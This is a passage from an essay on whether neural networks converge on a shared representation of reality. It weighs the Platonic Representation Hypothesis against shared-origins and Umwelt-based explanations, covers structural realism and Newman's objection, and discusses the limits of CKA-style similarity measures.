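
### Where the derivation needs an ideal world

One-to-one observation is the most demanding assumption. A black-and-white camera violates it by showing orange and blue as the same gray. In the example, gray has an overall probability of 0.75 and occurs next to red with probability 0.15, so PMI(red, gray) = log₂ 0.8 ≈ −0.32. A learner with a color camera finds red much more similar to orange than to blue, while a learner with the black-and-white camera finds red equally similar to both. More training would not remove this disagreement, even though both learners observe the same world.

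Captions lose information in the same way. The word "apple" doesn't specify whether the fruit is red or green. Huh and colleagues suggest that when one input carries less information, alignment is limited by what the two inputs have in common and by the capacity of the networks. In a preliminary test, they had a language model summarize very detailed descriptions of pictures at several lengths, and longer captions aligned better with the pictures. This supports the idea of such a limit, although a longer caption also gives the language model more words to average over, which might make its vector more stable.

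Later experiments also show that the amount of information matters. For video, *Dynamic Reflections* (2025) found that alignment depends strongly on how many frames and captions the models receive. *Understanding the Emergence of Multimodal Representation Alignment* (2025) found that the highest achievable alignment falls as more of the information is unique to one modality, and that increasing model size does not make up for this loss.

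The derivation also assumes that both learners sample the same events at the same rates, but photographs and texts cover different selections of events. People photograph weddings more often than tax returns, and they rarely write down what everyone can see. Even with perfect observations, two learners would get different PMI tables if one saw mostly weddings and the other read mostly about taxes.

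The scores must also be inner products of vectors, and not every table of numbers can be written that way. If half the pairs in the color example were positive, *c* would be zero, and red and blue would each need a score of 0.68 with themselves and −1.32 with each other. No vectors can do this, because the absolute value of an inner product is never larger than the product of the two vectors' lengths, which here is 0.68. InfoNCE avoids this failure because it leaves the offset free, but some tables fail for every offset.

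Huh and colleagues prove that a suitable offset exists if the world is smooth enough, which roughly means that different events co-occur at nearly uniform rates and each event is very likely to occur near itself. The likelihood required for the second part contains a factor of *e*^(*N*δ), where *N* is the number of events and δ is the spread of the PMI values between different events. For 1,000 events and a spread of only 0.01, it is about 22,000. Huh and colleagues call the condition "somewhat strict" and note that it is sufficient but probably not necessary. The color example supports the claim that it isn't necessary, since it has an exact solution without meeting the condition.

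The proof covers contrastive learners with enough data, enough dimensions and perfect training. The language models in the Wikipedia experiment learned by predicting text, so the proof does not strictly apply to them. Balestriero and LeCun's *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) proves a related theorem for another family of learners. In reply, *Same-State Pairs Make One JEPA Proof of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis Vacuous* (2026) challenges one such proof.

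Even in the ideal world, the learners recover only part of the truth. *P*_co does not record which event came first, so a world where thunder follows lightning and one where lightning follows thunder could give the same table. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that the similarities capture only "certain pairwise statistics" of the world. They also allow an event to be any variable that indexes observations, with no further physical meaning. On that reading, the networks converge on the pattern in their observations, but the argument doesn't establish what produces it.

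### Color in pictures and words

Color allows a test with real data, because researchers have measured how similar different colors look to people. In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) compared text-trained models' representations of 18 English color words with the positions of those colors in CIELAB, a color space whose distances roughly match perceived differences. Using a form of RSA, they found modest but significant correlations. When the color words appeared in template sentences, the correlation reached 0.24 in BERT's best layer and 0.23 in ELECTRA's. Shuffling the colors removed the effect, and larger models generally matched CIELAB more closely.

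A simple table of PMI values, calculated from how often each color word appears near other words, had a best correlation of 0.17. Co-occurrence in text therefore carries some of the structure of color on its own, as the derivation would suggest, and trained language models recover more of it.

Huh and colleagues repeated the study with 20 color words and added images. They sampled 300,000 pairs of pixels, each no more than four pixels apart, from small photographs and calculated the PMI of each pair of colors. They arranged the colors in three dimensions so that colors with high PMI lay close together, and made similar arrangements from two language models' representations of the color words. After rotation and rescaling, all three arrangements looked much like CIELAB. Huh and colleagues judged the match by eye and gave no similarity score.

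The result is striking because the pixel counts involve no words and the language models were trained without pictures. The study is good evidence that pictures and text preserve a common structure, but some of that structure may come from the people who made them. CIELAB describes human color vision, not light itself. The photographs came from cameras designed to suit human eyes, and people who see color this way chose the words. An animal with different color receptors might need a different color space.

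### What the authors concede and their critics dispute

If images and text lead to the same representation, as the hypothesis claims, training on images should improve language models, and translating between the two should be easy, perhaps even without matched examples. Huh and colleagues also expect larger models to make fewer false statements, provided that their training data are diverse and lose little information. They expect larger models to exaggerate the biases in their data less but reflect them more accurately. This last prediction is awkward for a realist, because a model that accurately reflects biased data has converged on the data rather than the world.

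They also acknowledge that some information belongs to one modality. Words can't fully convey the experience of watching a total solar eclipse, and it is hard to see how a picture could express "I believe in the freedom of speech". Robotics has not yet shown the same convergence, which they attribute partly to slow, expensive hardware and a shortage of varied data. They add that developers' preference for human-like systems, or the available computer chips favoring certain designs, could make networks alike even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

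Special-purpose systems may not converge. A program that predicts protein structures and one that keeps a car in its lane may gain little from a common representation, and each might do well with shortcuts that have little connection to reality. The hypothesis therefore covers only systems trained to do many things. This restriction is reasonable, but it makes the hypothesis harder to refute, because a defender can dismiss any system that fails to converge as too narrow.

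Isola told Quanta Magazine that half the research community calls the hypothesis obvious and the other half obviously wrong. Alexei Efros, who has advised three of the four authors, thinks it is wrong. He points out that the Wikipedia pictures and captions contain very similar information by design, while much of what people encounter is hard to translate. For example, he says, reading a museum's catalog is no substitute for seeing the art. Christopher Wolfram, who studies similarity between language models, questions how far results from a single dataset generalize. Jeff Clune doubts that any simple explanation can account for systems with a trillion parameters.

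Isola replies that science looks for universals, and that what models have in common explains more than how they differ. This makes sense as a research strategy but is weaker as a defense of the hypothesis, because a claim that all capable networks are converging has to account for the cases where they differ. Efros's objection is also hard to dismiss, since the derivation assumes that pictures and text carry the same information.

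Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap between a score of 0.16 and the theoretical maximum of 1 is mostly noise or reflects large, unexplained differences. Larger language models have not settled the question. On the same Wikipedia benchmark, Balestriero and LeCun measured 0.154 for a model with 72 billion parameters and 0.184 for a much smaller text model they trained on different descriptions of the same scene. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) questions the benchmark and repeats the comparison with up to millions of items. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) compares alignment across different pairs of models, which is more useful than comparing a score with the maximum. Separately trained vision and language models can be as closely aligned as models deliberately trained to match images with text, but they are far less alike than two models of the same modality.

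## Two rival explanations: shared origins and shared tasks

On the shared-origins explanation, networks develop similar representations because they learn from overlapping human-made data, use the same few designs, and come out of one research community. The Wikipedia pictures and captions that Huh and colleagues compared, for example, have more in common than the scenes they show, because people chose what to photograph and what to write about it. On the shared-tasks explanation, networks develop similar representations because they have to do similar things. Neither explanation requires networks to be approaching a single correct representation of the world.

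### Shared origins

In *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, Akhil Ramidi and Kevin Scharp describe how closely recordings follow the human senses. Ordinary color photographs record only light with wavelengths of about 380 to 780 nanometres, the range people can see. JPEG compression discards detail that people rarely notice, and most pictures show the world from human eye level. Sound recordings cover the range of human hearing, often in stereo because people have two ears. A species that lived deep underwater would presumably record different things in different ways.

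Text goes through a similar filter. People who describe a hiking trip use "mountain", "trail" and "camping" together because they came across those things together, and photographs of the trip show them together too. A language model and a vision model can both learn these patterns, but only from what hikers chose to record. Comparing images with text rules out the quirks of a single dataset as the explanation for convergence, but this common source could still explain it.

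Networks can agree even about things that don't exist. Ramidi and Scharp point out that "dragon" sits near "serpent" and "monster" in English, its Portuguese counterpart sits near "serpente" and "monstro", and pictures of dragons resemble pictures of serpents and monsters. Their claim that the framework of Huh and colleagues cannot model this agreement is too strong, because Huh and colleagues allow an event to be anything that indexes observations, which could include a painter's idea of a dragon. But then the "reality" behind the data includes whatever people imagine, and we cannot use agreement between networks to tell the real parts from the imaginary ones.

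The networks are also alike in design. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) compared language models on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. Untrained models had an average CKA of 0.864, while trained models had 0.612. Usama and Chang conclude that much of the similarity comes from design rather than learning. The untrained score is weak evidence for this, because even unrelated random vectors of width 4,096 would score about 0.84 on 800 inputs by the formula of Murphy and colleagues.

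Another of their results is harder for realists to explain. Their 14 main models were more alike on problems that most of them failed (CKA 0.897) than on problems that most of them solved (0.830), and neighbor overlap showed the same pattern. If networks agree because they represent the world correctly, they should be more alike on the problems they solve. This was true only in grade-school mathematics, where CKA was 0.89 on the easy problems and 0.76 on the hard ones. Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic has few correct methods, so models that succeed have to work alike.

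Networks also resemble each other because researchers make similar choices, and a defender of shared origins can give this more weight than Huh and colleagues do. Laboratories copy designs that score well on popular benchmarks and drop the others. The largest models also need more text than almost any source except the internet can supply, so they probably share the most training data. Agreement between networks could then rise with size and competence even if neither brought a network closer to the truth.

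*Representing Beauty* (2025) offers the realist reply that networks also resemble human brains, which do not share the networks' datasets or designs. This is a reasonable answer to the point about design, but a weaker one to the point about data, because human brains produced the data. Ramidi and Scharp suggest that text, images and sound might align because one kind of brain organizes every input in a similar way. In blind people, for example, the visual cortex takes on touch-related work such as reading Braille.

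A better reply is that the patterns in human data come from the world. People mention trails and mountains together because there are trails on mountains. Ramidi and Scharp accept this, and reject only the further inference that networks converge on a fundamental reality behind human experience. On their account, agreement between networks reflects patterns in the world as people experience it, but cannot reveal what human experience distorts or leaves out. To test whether networks learn the world's own structure or only human experience of it, they propose generating images, sound and text from a simulated world whose structure the researchers know, and checking whether separately trained networks recover that structure. They also propose comparing models trained on human data with brain recordings from other primates.

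### The bee and the bat

The shared-tasks explanation comes from biology. Jakob von Uexküll (1864–1944), a German-speaking biologist from Estonia, used the German word for "environment", *Umwelt*, to mean the world as a particular creature perceives it and acts in it. In *A Foray into the Worlds of Animals and Humans* (1934; an older translation is titled *A Stroll Through the Worlds of Animals and Men*), Uexküll calls an animal's environment "only a piece cut out of its surroundings" and gives the tick as an example. The female, blind and deaf, waits on a twig until she smells butyric acid, which the skin of every mammal gives off. She then drops, and if she lands on something warm, she finds a hairless spot and drinks. Experiments with artificial membranes showed that she will drink any liquid of the right temperature. The mammal's color, shape and voice play no part in her Umwelt.

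Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026), in *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, extend the idea to neural networks. One of their examples is the bee, which can't see red but sees ultraviolet patterns on flowers that people miss. A bat that hunts moths by echo has no use for those patterns, and the bee doesn't need to detect moths, but both need to avoid flying into trees. On this hypothesis, the bee and the bat represent the world alike only where their ways of life overlap, and neither representation is more correct.

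A creature's Umwelt depends on its surroundings, senses, possible actions, goals and energy supply. A network's equivalent depends on its training data, design and learning objective. Bosch and colleagues therefore predict only partial alignment, in which some systems share some representations. A network that distinguishes dog breeds and one that detects tumors will respond to different features of an image, and neither is a worse model of the world. Leaving out information can be an advantage, since a brain that processed the whole visual field as sharply as the center of gaze would have to be about ten times larger.

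Bosch and colleagues think today's networks have similar representations because they share a human-centered Umwelt, with human-made data and designs partly inspired by the brain. Defenders of shared origins cite the same facts, and since an Umwelt includes data and design, the two explanations overlap. They differ on what the networks would have in common. If shared tasks explain the similarity, it should consist of features useful to both networks, whereas shared origins could lead both to represent a quirk of their data that is useful to neither.

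### Realism and pragmatism about world models

A world model is an internal representation that a system can use to predict and reason about its environment. Bosch and colleagues contrast two views of what makes a world model good. Realists consider it good if it corresponds to a structure that the world has independently of any observer, while pragmatists consider it good if it helps the system achieve its goals. A hunting tiger, for example, needs to know where its prey is and how to catch it, and a simulation of every particle in the forest would not help.

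Realists expect convergence on one target, so they think a system that deviates from it has not finished learning. Pragmatists can accept several equally good representations that serve different purposes. Bosch and colleagues favor pragmatism because it fits the way cognitive neuroscientists work, but they do not claim to have settled the dispute.

Considering what a representation is for may also help with Fodor's problem of the horse in poor light. According to teleosemantic theories, a state represents whatever it has the function of tracking. A state that guides an animal's behavior toward dogs therefore represents dogs, even when a horse triggers it by mistake. The philosopher Nicholas Shea allows such functions to come from learning as well as evolution, so neural networks could have them too. Landau and Keren draw on this work to question whether anyone can assess what a representation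 is about without considering a task. If they are right, two networks could have identical similarity matrices and still represent different things, because their later layers use the information differently.

Uexküll's view was more radical than that of Bosch and colleagues. *Jakob von Uexküll's Concept of Umwelt* (Feiten, 2022) distinguishes two uses of the term. An Umwelt can be a selection from an environment that scientists can study, as seen from outside, or a world that the creature constructs and that only it experiences, as seen from inside. Uexküll thought that no Umwelt, including a scientist's, gives privileged access to a mind-independent world. Bosch and colleagues, however, speak of each system's "slice of reality", which suggests that there is a single reality.

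### Differences as adaptations

If all good systems approach the same optimum, the differences between them should be error or noise. Bosch and colleagues reply that the differences are too orderly to be either. Mantis shrimps have sixteen types of light receptor, while people have three. Bogong moths have visual neurons that work as a star compass. Even species that evolved in overlapping environments represent those environments differently. Among people, experience with reading, cars or Pokémon can produce specialized brain regions. Many image classifiers rely on texture where people rely on shape.

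These cases show that differences can be systematic, but a systematic difference need not be adaptive. Bosch and colleagues include color blindness, which is usually a handicap, and differences between networks with different random starts, which don't reflect different goals or niches. A realist could fairly call those differences noise. The animal cases also don't refute the hypothesis of Huh and colleagues, which covers only systems that perform many tasks and receive enough of the same information.

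Multimodal networks provide more direct evidence that differences can be useful. Ramidi and Scharp cite *Understanding the Emergence of Multimodal Representation Alignment*, which found in experiments that pushing networks to align more could make them perform worse when each modality carried information the other lacked. Their example is detecting sarcasm, where a speaker's tone or face can reverse the meaning of the words. A representation that kept only what the modalities share would lose that information.

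### Why do tasks overlap?

Even if shared tasks explain the agreement, a realist can ask why so many tasks require the same distinctions. Huh and colleagues argue that a representation of reality would be useful for "any task grounded in reality". On this view, tasks overlap because creatures and networks deal with the same world. For example, animals can use eyes, whiskers or echoes to detect the same solid obstacle.

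Allen's *Umwelt or Umwelten?* partly supports this reply. He accepts that animals perceive the world differently, but thinks it is possible, and perhaps unavoidable, to adopt a common framework for what exists. Bosch and colleagues seem to rely on such a framework when they say, in their account of pragmatism, that vision and language models align because both must represent "the same coarse-grained causal structure".

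Bosch and colleagues anticipate the objection and answer it with an example from evolution. Light receptors evolved several times independently, which shows that similar solutions can arise wherever animals share deep needs. They admit that this may seem to bring back a universal structure of the world. But they reply that the overlap might involve only a few Umwelts, and that a solution that suits those few need not be best for all. They accept that all animals may represent some things, such as solid obstacles, and dispute only how common and important such universals are.

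They also doubt that scale would remove the differences. In their view, a bee with a bigger brain and more data would not acquire human representations. An enormous network might contain every Umwelt, but it would need some way to select the relevant part, and only portions of it would resemble any particular animal's representations.

This is a good answer to the claim that there is one best representation, but a weaker one to a modest realism on which each system gets part of the same world right. The ultraviolet patterns on a petal are real even though people cannot see them, and a feature that three species track can be as real as one that all species track. The remaining dispute is about systems with many tasks. Huh and colleagues expect these systems to become alike as they take on more tasks, whereas Bosch and colleagues expect differences in goals, bodies and resources to prevent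 this.

### What each explanation predicts

| Case | One world | Shared origins | Shared tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disjoint training data | Agreement survives if both datasets are broad and carry the same information | Agreement falls, especially if people did not produce or select one of the datasets | Agreement survives where the tasks require the same distinctions |
| Different tasks | General-purpose systems still agree, but narrow ones may not | Agreement survives if data and design stay the same | Agreement shrinks to what the tasks have in common |
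| Larger scale | Agreement keeps rising toward one endpoint | Agreement rises only if larger models have more data and design in common | Agreement rises as abilities overlap more, but stops short of a single endpoint |
| Comparison with humans | Capable general-purpose networks resemble people, even without human-made data | Networks resemble people to the extent that people shaped their data and design | Networks resemble people where they face similar demands |
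| Remaining differences | They reflect error, missing information or limited capacity | They follow differences in data sources and design | They follow differences in needs, and help each system with its own work |

All three explanations predict that large, general-purpose networks trained on internet data will agree substantially with one another and will resemble people. All three are also compatible with agreement that grows with scale. Most published comparisons involve such networks, so they cannot show which explanation is correct.

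Some experiments change only the data or only the design, but this helps separate the explanations only if the change is large enough. Photographs from two countries may have no image in common, but people took all of them, so continued agreement between networks would fit every explanation. Recordings of bat echoes would be a harder test for shared origins. If a network trained on them agreed with one trained on photographs, human-made data could not be the whole explanation. If the networks disagreed, a realist could still say that echoes and photographs carry different information. Changing the task while keeping the data and design fixed tests the shared-tasks explanation, but continued agreement would not show whether the networks agree because they represent one world or because they have shared origins.

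The remaining differences between networks may be more informative. Researchers could remove a feature that one network has and another lacks, then test the first network on data from a new source. If its performance drops, the feature was useful, as the shared-tasks explanation predicts. If its performance stays the same, the feature may be noise or a quirk of the original data. Even if performance drops, a realist could reply that a larger version of the second network would have learned the feature too, so researchers would have to repeat the comparison at several sizes.

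## The structural view: only relations are shared

CKA, RSA and neighbor overlap all compare how near or far apart two networks place the same inputs. A high score can show that these relations are similar in both networks, but not what either network represents the inputs as. At most, such scores could directly support structural realism, the view that scientific theories correctly describe the relations between things, though not necessarily their nature.

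### Keeping the equations and dropping the aether

The philosopher John Worrall brought structural realism into the current debate in 1989. He wanted to accept both the no-miracles argument and Laudan's historical evidence against it. His main example, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism* (2007) recounts, was the history of theories of light. Augustin Fresnel thought light was a vibration in a solid, elastic aether. James Clerk Maxwell's theory replaced the aether with the electromagnetic field but kept Fresnel's equations for how much light a surface reflects. Worrall concluded that the continuity was "one of form or structure, not of content". On his view, we should believe what a good theory implies about relations and suspend judgment about the things related.

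Even phlogiston fits this pattern to some extent. Chemists who believed in it and those who replaced it with oxygen agreed that burning, breathing and the calcination of metals were the same kind of process, and that smelting an ore was the reverse.

The structural view appeals to people who study networks because two networks can give a beagle completely different vectors and still place it near the same things, much as Fresnel and Maxwell agreed on the equations for light but disagreed about what light is. The view also requires weaker evidence than full realism. But Fresnel's equations relate properties of light, whereas a similarity matrix relates inputs, such as photographs of dogs. A structural realist about networks still has to show that the relations among the photographs match relations among the dogs. The shared relations may also be coarse, since networks seem to give an input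 the same neighbors but not the same distances to them.

### Networks that name colors

Paul Churchland proposed that a concept's meaning depends on its position in the space of a network's possible activity, so that nearby points have similar meanings. Jerry Fodor and Ernie Lepore objected in 1992 that this makes sense only within a single space. To compare your concept of a dog with mine, we would first have to know that our spaces have the same dimensions and that those dimensions mean the same thing. That requires an account of sameness of meaning, which Churchland's proposal was supposed to provide. Two networks with different numbers of units and different wiring would have no dimensions in common.

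Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, argued that the dimensions don't matter. For each of two networks, they measured the distance between its representations of every pair of inputs, then correlated the two lists of distances. This method is almost the same as RSA, except that it correlates the distances themselves rather than their ranks.

Laakso and Cottrell tested the method on small networks that learned to label color samples as red, yellow, green, blue or purple. They coded the 627 samples in four ways, which they compared to the sensory systems of different species. Three codings used measurements of the light from each sample, one as decimals, one as binary digits and one as bumps of activity across several units. The fourth left out the light measurements and gave the network only the three digits of the sample's number, from 001 to 627. Because the samples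 were sorted by color, the number still carried some information about the right answer.

Networks trained on the same coding from different random starts had correlations above 0.87. Across the three light codings, the correlations were above 0.8. Those codings already resembled one another before training, with correlations of about 0.6 to nearly 1, which makes this agreement less surprising. The serial numbers were almost unrelated to the other codings, and the networks trained on them agreed somewhat less with the rest. In a second experiment, networks with three to ten units in the middle layer agreed closely (0.93 on average) if they had the same coding. The correlation between networks trained on light measurements and those trained on serial numbers was only about 0.3, which Laakso and Cottrell attributed to shorter training.

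So the method works across networks of different sizes, as Churchland needed, but the agreement was weakest where the inputs differed most. All the networks also had to choose among the same five answers, which would push samples of the same color together however the inputs were encoded. The result therefore fits the shared-tasks explanation at least as well as the realist one.

Churchland nevertheless called the work "a decisive answer" to the challenge. Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, replied that he had answered a different question. They had asked how people with different beliefs could have similar concepts, whereas Laakso and Cottrell had shown how creatures with different numbers of neurons could be in similar brain states. The dimensions of a neural space are neurons, while those of a semantic space are properties such as hardness or weight.

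Their example is a person who thinks of rocks only as hard or soft, black or white, and heavy or light. A second person agrees on all three but also believes that rocks are more alive than turtles. The second person's space contains the first person's, and rocks occupy the same place in the shared part, yet the two concepts of a rock hardly seem alike. This counts against Churchland's suggestion to compare the part that two spaces have in common. It is less damaging to Laakso and Cottrell's method, which uses all the dimensions. If the test inputs included turtles, the odd belief would change the distance between turtles and rocks and lower the score. If the inputs were all rocks, the score might not change.

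The distinction between similar states and similar meanings still holds despite this reply. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues raise a related problem for representational similarity analysis (RSA). They show how incorrect inferences about mechanism could explain why studies comparing networks with primate visual systems have produced contradictory findings.

### Newman's objection

A more general objection to structural knowledge dates from 1928 and responds to Bertrand Russell's *The Analysis of Matter*. Russell argued that different perceptions must have different causes, so people can infer the structure of the outside world from the structure of their perceptions, but nothing else about it. If we hear notes of different pitch, for example, something in the world must vary with the pitch, but we can't know what it is in itself.

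Newman (1928), in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, first defined when two systems have the same structure. Let *A* be a set of things with a relation *R*, and *B* a set with a relation *S*. They have the same structure if the members of *A* and *B* can be matched one to one, so that two members of *A* stand in *R* exactly when their partners in *B* stand in *S*. For example, if someone maps a party by drawing a dot for each person and a line between any two who know each other, the map has the same structure as the party. The dots need not resemble the people, and being joined by a line need not resemble knowing each other.

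Newman pointed out that this freedom makes purely structural knowledge almost empty. Suppose a network places a beagle and a wolf close together and a fire engine far from both. Someone who knows only the structure of the world could say that it contains three things and that some relation *R* holds between exactly two of them. The same description fits a spoon, the Moon and a sparrow if we let *R* hold only between the spoon and the Moon.

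| Pair in the network | Close together? | Matching pair | Does *R* hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beagle and wolf | Yes | Spoon and Moon | Yes |
| Beagle and fire engine | No | Spoon and sparrow | No |
| Wolf and fire engine | No | Moon and sparrow | No |

The structures are identical, even though the spoon and the Moon have nothing in particular in common. This is possible because logicians usually define a relation as a set of pairs, and any set of pairs counts. Three things form three pairs (ignoring order), and *R* either holds or doesn't hold for each, so there are 2³ = 8 possible relations. These produce four different structures, with zero, one, two or three linked pairs, and any three things have each of these structures under some relation. So when we learn that *some* relation gives three things a particular structure, we learn only that there are three of them. The same construction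 works for a whole similarity matrix, with a number for each pair instead of a yes or no.

The claim becomes informative once we specify the relation. If *R* is "shares a recent ancestor with", it holds between the beagle and the wolf but not between the spoon and the Moon. Newman concluded that we learn something important from a structure only when it comes from "a given, definite, relation". But knowing which relation it is means knowing more than structure, and Russell had ruled that out.

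Structural realists have several replies. Joseph Melia and Juha Saatsi suggest counting only natural or causally significant relations, which would exclude the one between the spoon and the Moon. William Demopoulos objects that theories also make significant claims about relations that are not natural in this sense. James Ladyman holds that structure is the basic thing in the world, not just all we can know of it, and he denies that a relation is merely a set of pairs. Both kinds of reply seem reasonable, but both imply that we know more than a bare pattern of pairs.

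Others replace only the theoretical terms and keep the ordinary words for observable things. "Electrons leave tracks in cloud chambers" becomes "there are things of some kind that leave tracks in cloud chambers". Philosophers call the new sentence a Ramsey sentence, after Frank Ramsey. It isn't trivial, because it would be false if there were no tracks. But Demopoulos and Michael Friedman argued in 1985 that, beyond what the theory implies about observable things, such a sentence implies only how many things there are. *The Newman Objection to Ramsey Sentence Structuralism* (2013) lists two common misreadings of their result. One is that the whole sentence implies only how many things there are, which ignores its observable content. The other is that its structural part adds more to that content than the number of things.

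### What matched inputs settle

Newman's objection does not make agreement between networks trivial. Both networks receive the same inputs, or paired inputs such as a picture and its caption, so researchers can't choose which point in one network to match with which point in the other. Laakso and Cottrell acknowledged that their method depends on labeling each point with the input that produced it. The relation is also definite, since it is a distance or an inner product calculated from the vectors.

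Suppose two networks each represent the same three inputs as points and place two of those points close together. A researcher who could match any point in one network to any point in the other could always make the networks agree. If points must instead be matched by input, the networks would agree by chance only one time in three, and close agreement over a thousand inputs would be practically impossible by chance. Researchers have also translated between some models without paired inputs, which could not work unless the relations largely determined the matching.

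This connects the networks to each other and to their data, but not yet to things in the world. The inputs have the same role as observable things in a Ramsey sentence. Networks could represent the relations between photographs and captions differently, so it is informative when they represent them the same way. But if a realist adds only that *some* relation among things in the world has the same structure, Newman's objection returns, because that claim is true of any sufficiently large collection of things.

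Huh and colleagues do better than this because they name a relation, how often events occur together, and their proposal could turn out to be false. But they let an event be anything that indexes observations, so they describe how events are related without saying what the events are. This is a fairly thin structural realism about co-occurrence.

A realist might answer that the inputs have causes. A photograph shows a beagle because a beagle stood in front of the camera, and this connects the network's point for that photograph to a particular animal. *A Relational Response to Newman's Objection to Russell's Causal Theory of Perception* (2013) argues that Newman's objection extends to every causal theory of perception. Even if it doesn't, appealing to causes has another problem, because everything a network responds to has many causes.

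### Dogs, horses and poor light

Landau and Keren use this problem to argue that alignment cannot settle what a network's states represent. When an animal sees a dog, the causes of its brain state include the dog, the light reflected from the dog and the image on its retina. Nothing in the causal chain itself determines that the state is about the dog. Fodor's example of a horse misidentified in poor light adds a second difficulty, the disjunction problem. If states represent whatever causes them, the animal's state correctly represents the horse, and it is hard to see how any state could be mistaken.

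If two classifiers both group badly lit horses with dogs, they may both be wrong about the horses or both be right about some broader category. The similarity matrix would be the same in either case, so more inputs, larger models or a better similarity score would not show which is true.

Gröger and colleagues found that larger models can look more alike by chance, which Landau and Keren see as a practical version of the disjunction problem. The connection seems loose, because correcting for chance helps establish whether two networks really agree, while the disjunction problem is about what they represent if they do.

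Landau and Keren look for an answer in teleosemantic theories, which tie what a state represents to its function. In Ruth Millikan's version, the function comes from evolution, but networks have no evolutionary ancestors. In Donald Davidson's "Swampman" thought experiment, lightning strikes a swamp and happens to produce an exact copy of a living person. The copy behaves just as the person would, but on Millikan's theory its states would represent nothing because it has no history. Shea holds that functions can also come from learning, so he accepts this only until the copy begins to learn from success and failure.

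Defining a state's function by what training rewarded would help with the two classifiers. If training rewarded the answer "dog" for dogs and penalized it for horses, then calling a badly lit horse a dog is a mistake. But this function depends on the labels. If the people who labeled the photographs also took those horses for dogs, training rewarded the network for repeating their error, and its state may represent whatever people call a dog. The color networks raise a similar question. The ones that received only serial numbers learned to give the right color names, so on a theory based on function, they might have represented colors. But they never received any measurement of light, so on a theory based on causes, they would more likely have represented positions in a list.

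Language models are a harder case, since much of their training consists of predicting text. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, argues that a model represents things in the world only if its structure matches theirs and it uses that match in a way that explains its success at a task. He thinks this is possible in principle, but a model that deals only with text may not perform the right kind of task. If success means predicting the next word, the structure that explains it might be the structure of the text.

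### What would count as evidence

Landau and Keren think the question may be answerable, but researchers would have to identify the internal states that carry the content, show how these contribute to success and failure at particular tasks, and trace what later parts of the network do with them. They therefore favor mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out how a network's parts produce its behavior. By this standard, the experiment in which Cheng and colleagues put one model's state for "France" into another model is better evidence than a similarity score, because the second model's later layers could often use the transferred state.

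An example in Fodor and Lepore's reply to Churchland supports this emphasis on use. Suppose a pattern of activity makes a small-brained animal flee. If the same neurons were part of a larger brain, connected to each other as before, the same pattern might have a different effect or none, depending on the neurons' other connections. Comparing the patterns alone would not reveal the difference.

Evidence of use would still not show that a network's parts correspond to parts of the world. Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, argues that a network's inputs and outputs stand for things, such as a player's height or points per game, because people interpret them that way. He finds no general reason to think that the layers in between match their target in detail, and compares networks to highly idealized models. One of his examples is the lattice gas, which physicists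 have used to simulate flowing liquids. Its particles move between points on a grid in discrete time steps, unlike those of a real liquid, but the large-scale flow still comes out about right. Two lattice gas models would share this grid structure even though the liquid lacks it.

According to *Deep Neural Networks and Scientific Representation* (2026), Emily Sullivan argues that networks can represent their targets as toy models do, without matching them in detail. On her view, representation depends on whether scientists can interpret the model in a way that lets them draw valid conclusions about its target. This makes it easier for a network to represent the world, but it gives scientists' interpretation a larger role and agreement between networks a smaller one.

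Landau and Keren allow a modest reading of the Platonic hypothesis, in which networks share only a statistical model of their data's source. This reading is close to what remains of structural realism after Newman's objection. On it, the pattern that networks share is real and could have been different.

### Is the structure found or made?

Papers on machine learning rarely say whether the structure in a network was there to be discovered or is a product of training. Culcu (2025), in *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning*, tries to infer their position from their language with a framework published in November 2025. It applies up to three criteria to each paper. The first is whether the paper treats neurons and features as things in their own right or only as points in a web of relations. The second is whether it describes structure as discovered, with words like "uncover", or as imposed,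 with words like "design". If the structure is discovered, the third criterion is whether it consists of patterns in particular data or of abstract mathematical objects. The answers place a paper in one of four categories:

- **Structural realism**: structures exist in nature and science discovers them.
- **Structural idealism**: people impose structures on experience in order to organize and predict it.
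- **Eliminative structuralism**: only structures exist, and things are merely nodes in them.
- **Non-eliminative structuralism**: things exist too, but their position in an abstract structure defines them.

Culcu began with 27 papers and analyzed five, classifying three as structural idealism, one as eliminative structuralism, one as non-eliminative structuralism, and none as structural realism. Culcu concludes that the field overwhelmingly treats networks as tools that construct useful representations.

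Five papers can't support a conclusion about a whole field, as Culcu partly concedes. One person did all the coding and chose the papers partly because they were understandable without specialist knowledge. At least three of the five are about interpreting or explaining models, a subject likely to prompt talk of human purposes. The sample omits Huh and colleagues, whose talk of a shared model of reality would probably have counted as realist.

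The coding is also open to dispute. Culcu classifies Zachary Lipton's paper on interpretability as idealist partly because Lipton says that people want interpretations to serve goals they find hard to formalize. A structural realist could accept that claim about why people want explanations. The framework is more useful for separating positions that discussions of convergence tend to conflate. Culcu says that we should expect convergence across designs if networks discover real patterns, but networks that construct their representations from similar data for similar tasks could also converge.

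## How much convergence do the measurements show?

The convergence claim is that capable networks are alike and become more alike as they improve. Four papers from 2026 test both parts of this claim, using either the 1,024 Wikipedia pictures and captions that Huh and colleagues used or larger collections of the same kind. All four find that vision and language models agree far more often than expected by chance. The papers reach different conclusions about what the models agree on and whether the agreement is still growing.

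### Chance scores that grow with the network

Critics had found faults in CKA before this dispute. In 2022, Davari and colleagues showed that moving a subset of the points can change CKA a great deal while leaving the categories just as easy to separate. In the same year, Cui and colleagues proposed a correction for similarity that comes from the inputs themselves, since almost any network will place two nearly identical photographs close together. In 2024, Murphy and colleagues corrected for the effect of width.

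Gröger and colleagues extended this criticism to the evidence for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. They showed that width inflates CKA even when two networks do have something in common. Suppose half of the variation in each network's vectors comes from a common source, which should give a CKA of 0.25. As the layers get wider with the number of inputs fixed, the measured CKA climbs toward 1, so two wide networks can look nearly identical when their true similarity is modest.

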